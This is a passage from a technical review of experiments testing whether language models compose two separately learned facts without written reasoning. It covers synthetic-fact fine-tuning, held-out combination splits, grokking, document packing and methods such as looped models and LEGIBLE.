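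Counts of single names are less useful for this purpose. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either name alone no longer tracked accuracy. A famous bridge entity does not help much if few documents state the fact that the question needs, so researchers should match questions on how often the facts appear as well as the names.

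### When matching one variable unbalances another

To match novelists with well-known performers in frequency, an experimenter has to choose the most famous novelists. This choice, like the knowledge check, favours entities whose composed facts are more likely to be written out somewhere, so equalizing N(e2) can make N(e1, e3) less equal.

The position of each name matters too. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports that models recognize a fact more easily when its subject is common and its object rare than when the same fact is stated in reverse. Both versions contain the same two names, so matching on their combined frequency would treat them as equal. Experiments therefore need to match the frequencies of head, bridge and answer entities separately.

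In multiple-choice tests, the wrong options also need to be matched for popularity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) keeps each question fixed and changes only how popular the wrong answers are, and accuracy changes greatly. On one question from MuSiQue, a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici. Because the question and its facts stay the same, a change in accuracy can't come from the difficulty of composing the facts.

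Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, balanced four variables in questions that compare two entities: whether the correct entity was the more popular one, whether it came first, whether its name was associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own numerical estimates gave the right order. They sampled equally from all 16 combinations. On these questions, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct entity was the more popular one. For one small model, the order of the names mattered much more, with a ratio of almost 2.

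Balancing discards many questions, because each combination of variables can keep only as many questions as the rarest combination has. If the rarest of 16 combinations has 12 questions, the balanced set has 192, however many the experimenter started with. Balancing also controls only for the variables included. Lehmann and colleagues, for instance, measured popularity by page views, so differences in actual training counts could remain.

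### Changing the training data

Matched questions can still differ in ways that nobody has measured. If researchers instead train two models on different text and ask them the same questions, the difficulty is the same for both.

Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training text. This supports a causal link between relevant documents and recall, but the deletion removed about 30% of the training text, including everything else in those documents.

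*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller intervention. Researchers start from a saved checkpoint, edit the documents they think matter in the next portion of training text, and retrain the model on only that portion. The results support a link between co-occurrence and factual recall, but the methods for finding relevant documents did not fully account for what the models could do. To apply the method to two-hop questions, researchers could break up the documents that name both the head and the answer while leaving the single-hop facts in place. A model that composes should keep its answers, while one that relies on direct associations should lose many of them.

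Researchers can also change how often all the names appear in the training text. Chan and colleagues trained some small models on text where a few countries got most of the mentions, as is usual, and others on text that mentioned countries about equally often. The models trained on the more even text had a weaker early preference for common names and learned to answer correctly sooner. But to even out the mentions, the researchers had to select different passages, for example fewer about American politics and more about Madagascar, so the subject matter changed too.

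How often a name appears may matter less than the kind of sentence it appears in. Karmim and colleagues gave GPT-2 models extra training sentences that combined facts about invented people. The model correctly answered 54% of new two-hop questions about those people when the sentences left out the bridge entity, but only 2% when the sentences named it, even though it recalled more of the single-hop facts in the second case (96% compared with 83%). Both sets of sentences added mentions of the same people, so matching questions by number of mentions would not have accounted for whether the sentences named the bridge entity.

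## Teaching the model synthetic facts apart or together

Searching a corpus leaves some doubt about premise 4, that the model has learned no direct association from head to answer. Experimenters can remove most of this doubt by inventing the facts. If they make up a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace, the model can't have learned a link between the person and the birthplace in pretraining. It could learn one only from the fine-tuning text, which the experimenters write.

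Suppose one document states that Russ's spouse is Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model learns to predict "Hay" after "Russ" from the first document and "Showing" after "Hay" from the second, so no training step rewards it for predicting "Showing" after "Russ". If it can still say where Russ's spouse was born, and can do the same for many such couples, it must have used Hay to reach the answer. Random pairing also helps with premise 3, because the name "Russ" gives no clue to the city.

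### Facts in separate documents

The example comes from Balesni and colleagues, who invented 693 triplets of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, so many of the names are ordinary English words. For each triplet they wrote two single-hop questions and one two-hop question, and they answered the two-hop question once with written steps and once without.

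| | Triplets | Single-hop questions | Two-hop questions, both kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated set | 450 | Training | Training |
| Undemonstrated set | 243 | Training | Test |

They wrote every question-answer pair in 30 paraphrases, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. That gives 54,000 training pairs for the demonstrated set (450 × 4 × 30) and 14,580 for the undemonstrated set (243 × 2 × 30), or 68,580 in all.

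The demonstrated set shows the model what an immediate answer to a two-hop question looks like. Without it, the model might fail only because it had never practised answering such questions immediately. Training on this set also encourages the model to learn to compose, since composing would produce all 450 answers. But memorizing those answers would work equally well, so only the other 243 questions test whether the model can compose.

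Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single-hop facts and answered the new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. If every couple in the test has a different city, chance is 1 in 243, or about one correct answer in the whole test. For Llama 3, Balesni and colleagues also left out the demonstrations with written steps, and then all the demonstrations. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance both times.

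Each bridge entity in the demonstrations appears in two single-hop facts and only one two-hop question, so the model can memorize the composed answer by storing just one extra item per bridge. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio of questions to facts may be too low to make the model learn to compose, and experiments on models trained from scratch suggest that the ratio matters.

### Why shuffled answers make a stricter baseline

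Accuracy counts only the model's top choice. A model that had begun to compose might move the right city from 200th place to second and still score zero. Loss picks up such changes, because it depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For one question,

loss = −ln p(correct answer)

and lower is better. Balesni and colleagues compared the average loss on the correct answers with the average loss after shuffling, in which each question receives an answer belonging to some other test question.

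If the model gives all 243 cities the same probability, its loss is ln 243, about 5.5, on both correct and shuffled answers. If it composes weakly, so that the correct city is five times as likely as each of the others, the correct city has a probability of 5/247, or 2%, and a loss of 3.9, while a shuffled answer still has a loss of about 5.5. If the model also gave one particular city a probability of 10% on every question, its accuracy would stay near zero, but the lower loss on correct answers would still show that it composes.

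The loss on shuffled answers is also a better baseline than a fixed value such as ln 243. During training, a model learns which words are cities in this invented world, and that alone lowers its loss on correct and shuffled answers equally. A gap between the two losses can therefore come only from matching the right city to the right person.

For Llama 3 and Qwen, the open models on which Balesni and colleagues could measure this, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training. The models were therefore not ranking the correct city just below their top choice. But this comparison measures only the output, so a model could still have identified Hay internally and then failed to retrieve Hay's birthplace.

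### Two attempts at a repair

One possible cause was that the model identifies Hay only after the layers that store where Hay was born. To get the first facts stored in earlier layers than the second, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 in stages and updated only selected layers in each. Training in stages made the model worse at single-hop questions and at two-hop questions with written steps, though it could still answer some of both. Placing the facts in order slightly lowered the loss on immediate two-hop answers, but the loss stayed close to chance.

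They also tried to make the model identify the bridge entity by adding a second term to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss is high when the model's internal state during a two-hop question doesn't represent the bridge. One version of the loss translates the internal state into a predicted word and penalizes the model if that word isn't "Hay". The other measures how closely the state resembles the model's own input representation of "Hay". The constant c sets how much the bridge loss counts.

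The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed poor on the test questions, and accuracy did not improve. The model had apparently memorized the bridge for each training question instead of learning to retrieve bridges. This result provides little evidence about what would happen if a model did identify Hay while reading a new question, because the training never produced a model that did. Balesni and colleagues point out that their objective rewards the model for finding the bridge but not for using it in a second lookup.

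### Facts in the same document

In the next experiment, Balesni and colleagues kept the triplets and the test but put both facts of each triplet in one document. They always put the marriage first because of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Llama 3's accuracy on immediate two-hop answers then rose above zero. Its accuracy was also above zero without any fine-tuning when the prompt included the facts among those of ten other triplets.

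They count the same-document result as latent two-hop reasoning, in which learning the facts side by side somehow makes them easier to combine. They also suggest that the model may instead have learned a direct association, since "Showing" now follows "Russ" in the same text. Synthetic facts were attractive because they guaranteed that the model had never seen the two names together, and putting the facts in one document removes that guarantee.

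They also put other text between the two facts. Details about the couple, such as their heights and their love of climbing, made little difference. With facts about three other couples in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With facts about ten other couples, it fell to chance, though the loss was still lower on the correct answers than on random ones.

Neither result settles which reading is right. Suppose the same ten couples always appeared alongside Russ and Hay, and the model learned only that Russ goes with those eleven cities. Dividing its probability evenly among them would give a loss of ln 11, about 2.4, far below the 5.5 for an even guess among all 243 cities, even though the model had no idea which city was right. If the other couples changed from copy to copy, "Showing" would be the only city in every document about Russ, and a direct association could pick it out.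 Several tests could separate the readings better:

| Test | If the model composes | If it has a direct association |
|---|---|---|
| Ask where Russ himself was born, which no document states | It has little reason to prefer Showing | It tends to answer "Showing" |
| State the birthplace before the marriage in every document | It can still join the facts | It loses most of its advantage, because the city no longer follows "Russ" |
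| Count wrong answers when each document has several fixed couples | Its errors need not favour cities from Russ's documents | Its errors are mostly cities from Russ's documents |
| Later teach the model a different birthplace for Hay | Its answer about Russ's spouse changes | It still answers "Showing" |

The last test is informative mainly if the answer changes, since an unchanged answer might mean only that the new fact was hard to combine with the old one. When the facts appear in adjacent sentences, direct association is the simpler explanation, because ordinary next-word training would produce it without any further ability.

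### Joining a synthetic fact to a real one

A model learns facts differently in a short fine-tuning run than over trillions of tokens of pretraining. If it fails to combine two newly learned facts in a fully synthetic question, that may be only weak evidence of how it uses facts it learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues addressed this with semi-synthetic questions, in which the first fact is synthetic and the second is real.

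The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala. The model may already have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. The researchers then asked it who created Nadia's favourite language. They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 synthetic facts, and trained a separate model on each, with three training runs per dataset. Across the datasets, they asked 63 types of two-hop question.

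| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| New fact, such as Nadia's favourite language | Over 99% |
| Real fact, such as the creator of Scala | About 65% |
| Two-hop question, without written steps | About 20% |

The models answered 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, but they could recall the real fact for only about 65% of them. If nearly all the correct answers came from that 65%, the models composed the two facts in about 31% of those cases (20 ÷ 65). Results varied widely with the type of bridge and answer, so this average doesn't describe any one kind of question.

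The evidence for composition is strong because no training text connected Nadia with Odersky. She could not have appeared in the pretraining text, and the fine-tuning text gave only her favourite language, so the model had to link her to Odersky through Scala.

A model could get some of these answers right by always guessing a popular one. Its loss would then be no lower on correct answers than on shuffled ones, because the popular answer is just as common after shuffling. In the experiment, the loss was much lower on correct answers, so a preference for popular answers can't explain the result.

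Name clues are harder to exclude. In one of their examples, Balesni and colleagues give Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. Shuffling wouldn't expose a guess based on the surname, because the clue points to the correct answer. Their claim that shortcuts are impossible in this experiment is therefore a little too strong for countries, though it holds for favourite programming languages, which a surname can't reveal. Asking the two-hop questions before fine-tuning would show how much the names help the model guess.

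It is unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. In preliminary runs, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain it. They hypothesize that the model fails in the fully synthetic case because it learns "Hay" in two forms that don't match, one as the output of the first fact and one as the input to the second. Scala appeared in both roles many times during pretraining, so its two forms may already match. They offer this as speculation and say the semi-synthetic success surprised them.

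*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which help a model extend newly learned facts to new cases, from "inert" ones, which the model can recall but doesn't use this way. Testing whether a simple linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning predicted which kind it was more accurately than testing whether the model could recall it. The experiment concerned statistical guesses, not two-hop questions, but it suggests that a model can pass the knowledge check on facts it can't build on.

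### The earlier test with 20 people and 20 cities

Balesni and colleagues adapted their semi-synthetic design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024). In that paper, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt randomly paired 20 fictional people with 20 real cities and made the new fact either the first or the second hop. In the first-hop version, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and has to say what language people speak in his city. In the second-hop version, it learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

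Feng and colleagues ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. A rank of 0 means the correct answer came first, and random ordering of 20 answers gives an average rank of 9.5. They also fine-tuned OLMo-7B with some of its 32 layers frozen, so that training could store the new facts only in the unfrozen layers.

| Layers that training could not change | First-hop version | Second-hop version |
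|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The last row checks whether the names contained clues to the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked the answers at or near chance, so it could infer almost nothing from the names.

In the other three rows, the model learned the new facts perfectly, but whether it could use them depended on which layers it could store them in. The first fact in the chain has to be in the early or middle layers and the second in the late ones, as expected if the model looks up the two facts in sequence. When training could change every layer, it spread each fact over many of them, so the model could use the fact in either position. If Llama 3 stores facts in the same way, storing them in the wrong order is unlikely to have caused the failure on fully synthetic questions, which fits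 with the failed attempt to repair it.

Feng and colleagues also asked how a model learns to draw such conclusions. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They never told the model that Tokyo goes with the tiger. They trained it on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then taught it only the "dax" facts for 20 new people in the same cities and tested whether it could name their animals.

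The model did much better when it learned the "dax" facts before the "wug" sentences, or mixed with them, than when all the "wug" sentences came first. If the model has already learned John Doe's city, it can learn to get from the city to the animal, but otherwise it can only memorize the animal. The task was also easier than Balesni and colleagues' task, because the training data had about four people for every city, so the model had already been trained to use each city as a bridge before the test.

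They then used arithmetic on the weights to separate the learned procedure from the memorized answers. They took a model that had learned the "dax" facts and recorded how its weights changed as it then learned the "wug" sentences. They added that change to a copy that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The copy should produce the original animals if the change contained only stored answers, and the animals for the new cities if it contained a way of getting from cities to animals.

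| Copy trained on the new cities | Rank of animals for the new cities | Rank of the original animals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 9.13 | 8.55 |
| Change from learning "wug" sentences after the "dax" facts | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| Change from learning "wug" sentences alone | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The last row shows the pattern that memorized answers produce, because a model that had never learned the "dax" facts could only memorize the animals. The middle row mostly reflects a learned procedure, with some memorization, since the original animals also rose well above chance. The 20-way ranking is a lenient measure, but the difference between these two rows is large. In the other models tested, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the transfer carried over more of the original answers.

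All these results depend on the learning rate. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, OLMo-7B learned the new facts and could draw conclusions from them. At 10⁻⁵, it learned the facts about as well but was much worse at drawing conclusions. Feng and colleagues mainly report results from the learning rates at which the model composed most reliably. This is a reasonable way to show that the model can compose, but not to estimate how often it does. A team that tried only the higher rate could have seen the model pass every knowledge check and reported that it failed to compose.

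### Documents that share a training sequence

Two facts written in separate documents still appear together if the training software packs those documents into the same sequence. Suppose an experimenter packed the 68,580 training pairs at random, 100 to a sequence. Each of the 30 statements of Russ's marriage would have 99 neighbours, and 30 of the other 68,579 pairs would state Hay's birthplace. On average, a statement of one fact would share a sequence with a statement of the other about 1.3 times (30 × 99 × 30 ÷ 68,579). An experimenter can make this overlap harmless by blocking attention between documents, so that the model can't use one while predicting the words of another.

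Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) varied packing on purpose in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They continued pretraining Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions. They drew the articles in each sequence from the list that accompanies a question, which includes the articles needed to answer it and some distractors. The models then answered questions without seeing the articles.

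These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on HotpotQA:

| How the articles were arranged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One per sequence | 58.6% |
| Two per sequence, new pairs in every pass through the data | 63.7% |
| The same, with attention between articles blocked | 61.2% |
| Two per sequence, same pairs in every pass, order reshuffled | 61.2% |
| Two per sequence, same pairs and same order in every pass | 57.0% |

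Prato and colleagues conclude that packing helps only if articles can attend to each other and the pairs keep changing. The table only partly supports the first condition, because about half of the five-point gain remains when attention between articles is blocked. A second run with twice as many sequences per training step fits their conclusion better, since blocking attention cut the gain from 5.7 points to 0.2. Packing more articles together helped up to a point, but with ten per sequence Gemma's accuracy fell to 57.7%, and it got the content wrong for nearly half the articles whose titles it recalled correctly.

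Changing the pairs between passes could help by bringing together the two articles a question needs. If a list has ten articles, random pairing puts those two in one sequence with a probability of 1 in 9. Fixed pairs would therefore keep them apart throughout training for eight out of nine questions, while ten passes with new pairs would bring them together at least once for 69% of questions. Reshuffling the order within fixed pairs brings no new articles together, yet it recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, so seeing each article in a varied context also seems to help.

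The study doesn't measure latent composition as defined here. Prato and colleagues call the task latent because the facts come from the model's weights, but their models write out the relevant articles before answering, which violates premise 2. The articles are also real, so they may have appeared in the pretraining data, and many HotpotQA questions need only one article. Packing also improved the models' recall of the right articles, which may account for much of the higher accuracy. The results do show that packing, which many papers never mention, can change a multi-hop score by several points.

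### Spurious failures and spurious successes

Balesni and colleagues called the first version of their paper *The Two-Hop Curse* and argued that language models lack a general ability to compose facts latently. After adding the semi-synthetic test, they concluded in the revised version that models can compose two facts learned separately if one comes from pretraining. The original result still held, but for a narrower case than the title implied.

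Balesni and colleagues also warn about the opposite error with real facts, in which a researcher who looks only at overall accuracy might mistake some successes for a general ability. In the revised version of their paper, they tested 19 models, including Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen models, on a sample of 1,500 of the two-hop questions that Biran and colleagues had compiled, and scored only the questions whose single-hop facts the model knew. Llama 3.1 405B, like several others, gave no correct answers without written steps in about half of the question categories, but with written steps it had some success in most of them. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the successes without written steps come from facts that appeared together in pretraining, as in their same-document experiment.

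Some of the zeros may also be due to chance. If only five questions in a category pass the knowledge check, a model that composes 20% of the time will miss all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). These scores also don't describe newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, which answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, though those questions were of a different kind.

Fully synthetic experiments therefore provide better evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model succeeds after learning the facts from separate documents, there are few explanations other than composition. If it fails, the cause could be the learning rate, the small number of composed examples for each bridge, or the short time in which the model learned the facts. But the training settings don't always explain failure. The failure that Karmim and colleagues found for people who had never appeared in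 a combined fact persisted across three sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 774 million parameters.

The result can also depend on which tokens the model is trained to predict. Many controlled studies train a model to predict only the answer, while ordinary language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a family of models that pass the bridge entity back through the same layers for a second lookup. When trained only on answers, two of the three variants answered almost every question about bridges absent from the two-hop training examples. When the models were trained on every token, accuracy on those questions rose and then fell even though the models could still recall both facts, so testing only at the end of training would have missed the peak.

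## Held-out combinations and what a failure to compose shows

Experimenters who add synthetic facts to a pretrained model can't see everything it learned earlier. If they train a small model from scratch instead, they have a complete list of the facts and composed answers in its training data. They usually train the model on every single-hop fact and some composed answers, then test it on held-out combinations, which are pairs of facts whose composed answer never appeared in training.

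### A world of 40,000 random facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to another entity chosen at random, which makes 40,000 single-hop facts. Entities and relations are arbitrary tokens, but if they had ordinary names, a single-hop training item might be "Imagine, performer, John Lennon" and a composed one "Imagine, performer, spouse, Yoko Ono". The model has to predict the last token.

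The researchers put 95% of the 40,000 facts in an in-distribution group and 5% in an out-of-distribution group. The model trains on every fact individually, but the training examples that combine facts use only the in-distribution group. The in-distribution test combines two facts from that group in pairings that were not in the training data. The out-of-distribution test combines two facts that the model has seen only individually.

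The ratio of composed to single facts is

φ = (composed training examples) ÷ (in-distribution single-hop facts)

At φ = 7.2, training includes 273,600 composed examples built from the 38,000 in-distribution facts, so each fact appears on average about seven times as the first hop and seven times as the second. These examples cover 38% of the roughly 722,000 possible in-distribution combinations (38,000 × 19).

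The model, a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, answered over 99% of the training items correctly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on held-out in-distribution combinations never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data. A team that stopped at 14,000 steps would have reported that the model couldn't compose. On out-of-distribution combinations, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

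Direct associations with the head entity can explain very little of the in-distribution success. At φ = 7.2, each head entity appears in training with about 137 composed answers and 20 directly related entities. The correct answer to a held-out question would be one of these entities less than 8% of the time by chance, so a model that chose only from them would score below 8%.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorizes needs 313,600 entries, one for each single fact and each composed example, while a model that composes needs at most 80,000, two for each single fact. Training penalizes large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less, and strengthening that penalty made the model generalize sooner.

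A higher ratio had the same effect. At φ = 18, the model reached 96.7% on the in-distribution test before it finished fitting the training data, although at that ratio the training data covers about 95% of the possible combinations. Adding entities and facts while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect.

### The II, OI, IO and OO splits

When both facts in a question are out-of-distribution, a failure doesn't show which fact caused it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, therefore separated four cases, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* also uses. Each case is named with two letters, one for the first fact and one for the second. "I" marks a fact from the group used in composed training examples, and "O" marks a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

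Suppose a model learns these four facts:

- The performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon (I).
- The performer of "Jealous Guy" is John Lennon (O).
- John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono (I).
- John Lennon's birthplace is Liverpool (O).

The model's composed training examples include the father of the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of the performer of "Mind Games", another Lennon song, so it gets practice composing with both facts marked I. None of the four questions in the table appears in training. The results come from the 8-layer model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which trained for 3.5 million steps on a random world of the same size, with φ = 7.2.

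| Held-out question | Split | Result for this kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine"? | II | Rises to 100% |
| Who is the spouse of the performer of "Jealous Guy"? | OI | Rises later, to over 80% |
| Where was the performer of "Imagine" born? | IO | Stays near zero |
| Where was the performer of "Jealous Guy" born? | OO | Stays near zero |

In both failures, the second fact is Lennon's birthplace, Liverpool. The model can state this fact when the question names Lennon. It has also used Lennon as a bridge in other composed examples and "birthplace" as the second relation for other people. It lacks only practice with questions that require Lennon's birthplace without naming him.

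A fact's position in training examples also matters. Ye and colleagues removed some in-distribution facts from the second position of every composed training example but kept them in the first. The model then failed on held-out questions that needed those facts second, though it could still use them first. An in-distribution fact (I) can therefore behave like an out-of-distribution one (O), so experimenters need to record which positions each fact occupied in the composed training examples.

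### Why an unpractised second fact fails

When the question names Lennon, the model's lower layers can retrieve Liverpool, and the upper layers only have to turn the internal representation of Liverpool into the output token. When the question names "Imagine", the lower layers find Lennon, and the upper layers have to retrieve Liverpool from the internal representation of him. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, training on single facts teaches the upper layers to output an answer that the model has already retrieved, but not to retrieve one. They learn to retrieve facts only if those facts serve as second hops in composed examples. Wang and colleagues had reached a similar explanation, in which the upper layers hold a second copy of those facts and training does not push the model to copy the others.

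The researchers tested this account by fitting a linear mapping from the model's state at layer 5 to its final state. The mapping was almost perfect for single-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers only output a finished answer, but much worse for two-hop questions. They also blocked the last position's attention to earlier positions in layers 6 to 8. Blocking attention to the named entity hardly affected single-hop answers, but blocking attention to the position that held the bridge cut two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

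A patching test helps explain why OI improves late. Patching replaces part of a model's internal state with a state from another input. In the example, the researchers would take the state for Lennon formed after "Jealous Guy, performer" and insert it into the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If the model represents Lennon the same way in both places, it should still answer "Yoko Ono".

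Early in training, such swaps usually failed. Swaps from in-distribution facts began to work as II accuracy rose, and those from out-of-distribution facts began to work later, as OI accuracy rose. Putting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was using the state.

Ye and colleagues call success on OI "illusory" because practised facts cause the model to represent unpractised first facts in a similar way. When they reduced the in-distribution share of the facts from 80% to 50% or 30%, the model no longer succeeded on OI. This is a good reason to doubt that it has learned a general rule for joining any two facts. But if a model reaches Yoko Ono through a shared representation of Lennon, it is still composing the answer, regardless of how that representation came to be shared.

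In the most direct test, the researchers gave the upper layers the missing training on out-of-distribution facts. They fed internal representations of an entity and a relation from these facts into layer 6 and trained the layers from there up to produce the answer. They alternated this with ordinary training and added no composed examples of these facts. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially within 7,750 steps. The model must therefore have already been able to find the bridge, but unable to use it when the second fact was out-of-distribution.

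### The looped model

The researchers also built a looped model, in which the bottom four layers and the top four share weights, so anything the lower layers learn about Lennon's birthplace is also available to the upper ones. If the account is right, looping should help most on IO and OO. Wang and colleagues had already found that similar sharing raised accuracy on their out-of-distribution test, though slowly.

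| Looped model and training data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, random facts | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, random facts | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts in sentences | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts in sentences | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

In the looped model, the bridge's internal state also came to resemble that of a named entity, as the account predicts. The researchers compared, for example, Lennon's state at layer 5 when he was an unnamed bridge with his state at layer 1 when he was named. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average across such bridges was 0.81 in the looped model and about zero in the ordinary one.

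The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. An appendix gives about 80% on OI and 60% on OO for what appears to be the same GPT-style model on random facts, well below the 97% and 84% in the main results. For the Wikidata questions, the researchers let each answer appear in at most 20% of the questions that share the same two relations, so guessing the most common answer is unlikely to explain the scores on IO and OO.

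Looping makes facts available in the upper layers, but it also changes other things, such as halving the number of separate layers the model has to learn. The looped result alone would therefore be modest evidence for the account. Retraining only the upper layers also worked, which makes the account much more convincing.

### What success on each split shows

Success on II rules out a stored answer to that exact question, because the question never appeared in training. It doesn't show that the model can use a fact it learned only as a single statement. In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a model only on composed examples, with no single-hop facts, and it still learned to answer II questions. It could have learned that Lennon leads to Yoko Ono from questions about his other songs. This still counts as latent composition, but it may depend on practice with the same second fact in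 other questions.

Success on OI shows that a model can combine a newly learned first fact with a practised second one. Success on IO would show that it can combine a practised first fact with a newly learned second one. OO is the strongest of the four tests because the model has practised neither fact in a composed example, so it has to apply what it learned from other pairs.

Even success on OO doesn't prove composition by itself. It needs support from evidence that the answer depends on the bridge entity. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who trained models on single facts and on examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself. Those models could answer two-hop questions without any composed training examples, but Lin and colleagues attribute this to a direct mapping from subject to answer. None of the four splits tests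 longer chains, which *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) treats as a separate problem called depth extrapolation.

Failure on OO shows only that one model, trained on particular data for a particular time, didn't compose those facts. Looping shows that a different architecture can succeed. Venuto and Venuto kept the ordinary architecture and changed only the data, in a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations with φ = 12.6. They also trained the model on each single fact in a second format, with a meaningless placeholder in front. In this format, "John Lennon, birthplace" occupies the same positions as "performer, birthplace" in the two-hop question about "Imagine", so Lennon's name is where the model would form its representation of the bridge.

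The model eventually answered all the OO questions, although training still contained no composed examples of those facts. It failed when only the out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format. It also failed, even on II questions, when the researchers removed all composed examples. The new format therefore helped only when the model could also learn composition from other facts in the same format.

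It is unclear why this works. The placeholder moves Lennon's name but doesn't hide it, so the lower layers could still retrieve Liverpool and leave the upper layers without practice. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the shared format makes the model more likely to process practised and unpractised facts in the same way.

An ordinary transformer can also use unpractised facts in other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained one to compare two entities, for example to say which is older, and it succeeded on held-out comparisons even when neither age had appeared in a comparison during training. The model looks up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts in its upper layers. This supports the view that the failure on OO comes from having to look up one fact after the other.

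### Changing how a pretrained model stores a new fact

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests whether the way a model learns a fact causes a similar failure in pretrained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the researcher changed a fact in each of three models, for example by teaching the model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The researcher then asked a two-hop question, in this case who the head of state of that person's country is. The first hop was always the changed fact, and the second was a fact the model may already have known.

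After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-hop questions. Before fine-tuning, they correctly answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions about their original facts. Adding practice questions written by another language model didn't help much, and the models scored 27–34%.

The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training objective. The model reads a description such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name, and the term pushes its internal state at the end of the description towards the state it has when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. This raised accuracy to 62–71% without using any two-hop training questions.

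These scores count a short output as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it, even if the model names the bridge first, which would violate premise 2. A stricter score counts an output as wrong if it names the bridge or the old answer. On that score, LEGIBLE reached 45–53%, compared with 30–37% for the models' original facts and at most 27% for the competing methods, so the improvement doesn't depend on written steps.

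Patching suggests that the models could still perform the second lookup after ordinary fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B, the researcher replaced only the state at the bridge, using the original model's state for the new entity. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on how the model had learned the fact, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" without making Japan available to the second lookup.

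This is good evidence that the way a model stores a new first fact can cause a failure to compose. LEGIBLE also raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic questions from 17% to 49%. The same model answered 67% correctly when the question named the bridge, so much of the remaining failure came from second facts it couldn't recall.

The experiment doesn't test the failures on IO and OO, because the second fact was an old one that the model could have practised in pretraining. When the changed fact came second instead, ordinary fine-tuning scored 81–89%, but the correct answer was the name that fine-tuning had trained the model to produce, so this result doesn't clearly contradict those from the small models. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 also kept only 42% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, so some of its successes may come from a general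 tendency to repeat the new name.

### From small models to large ones

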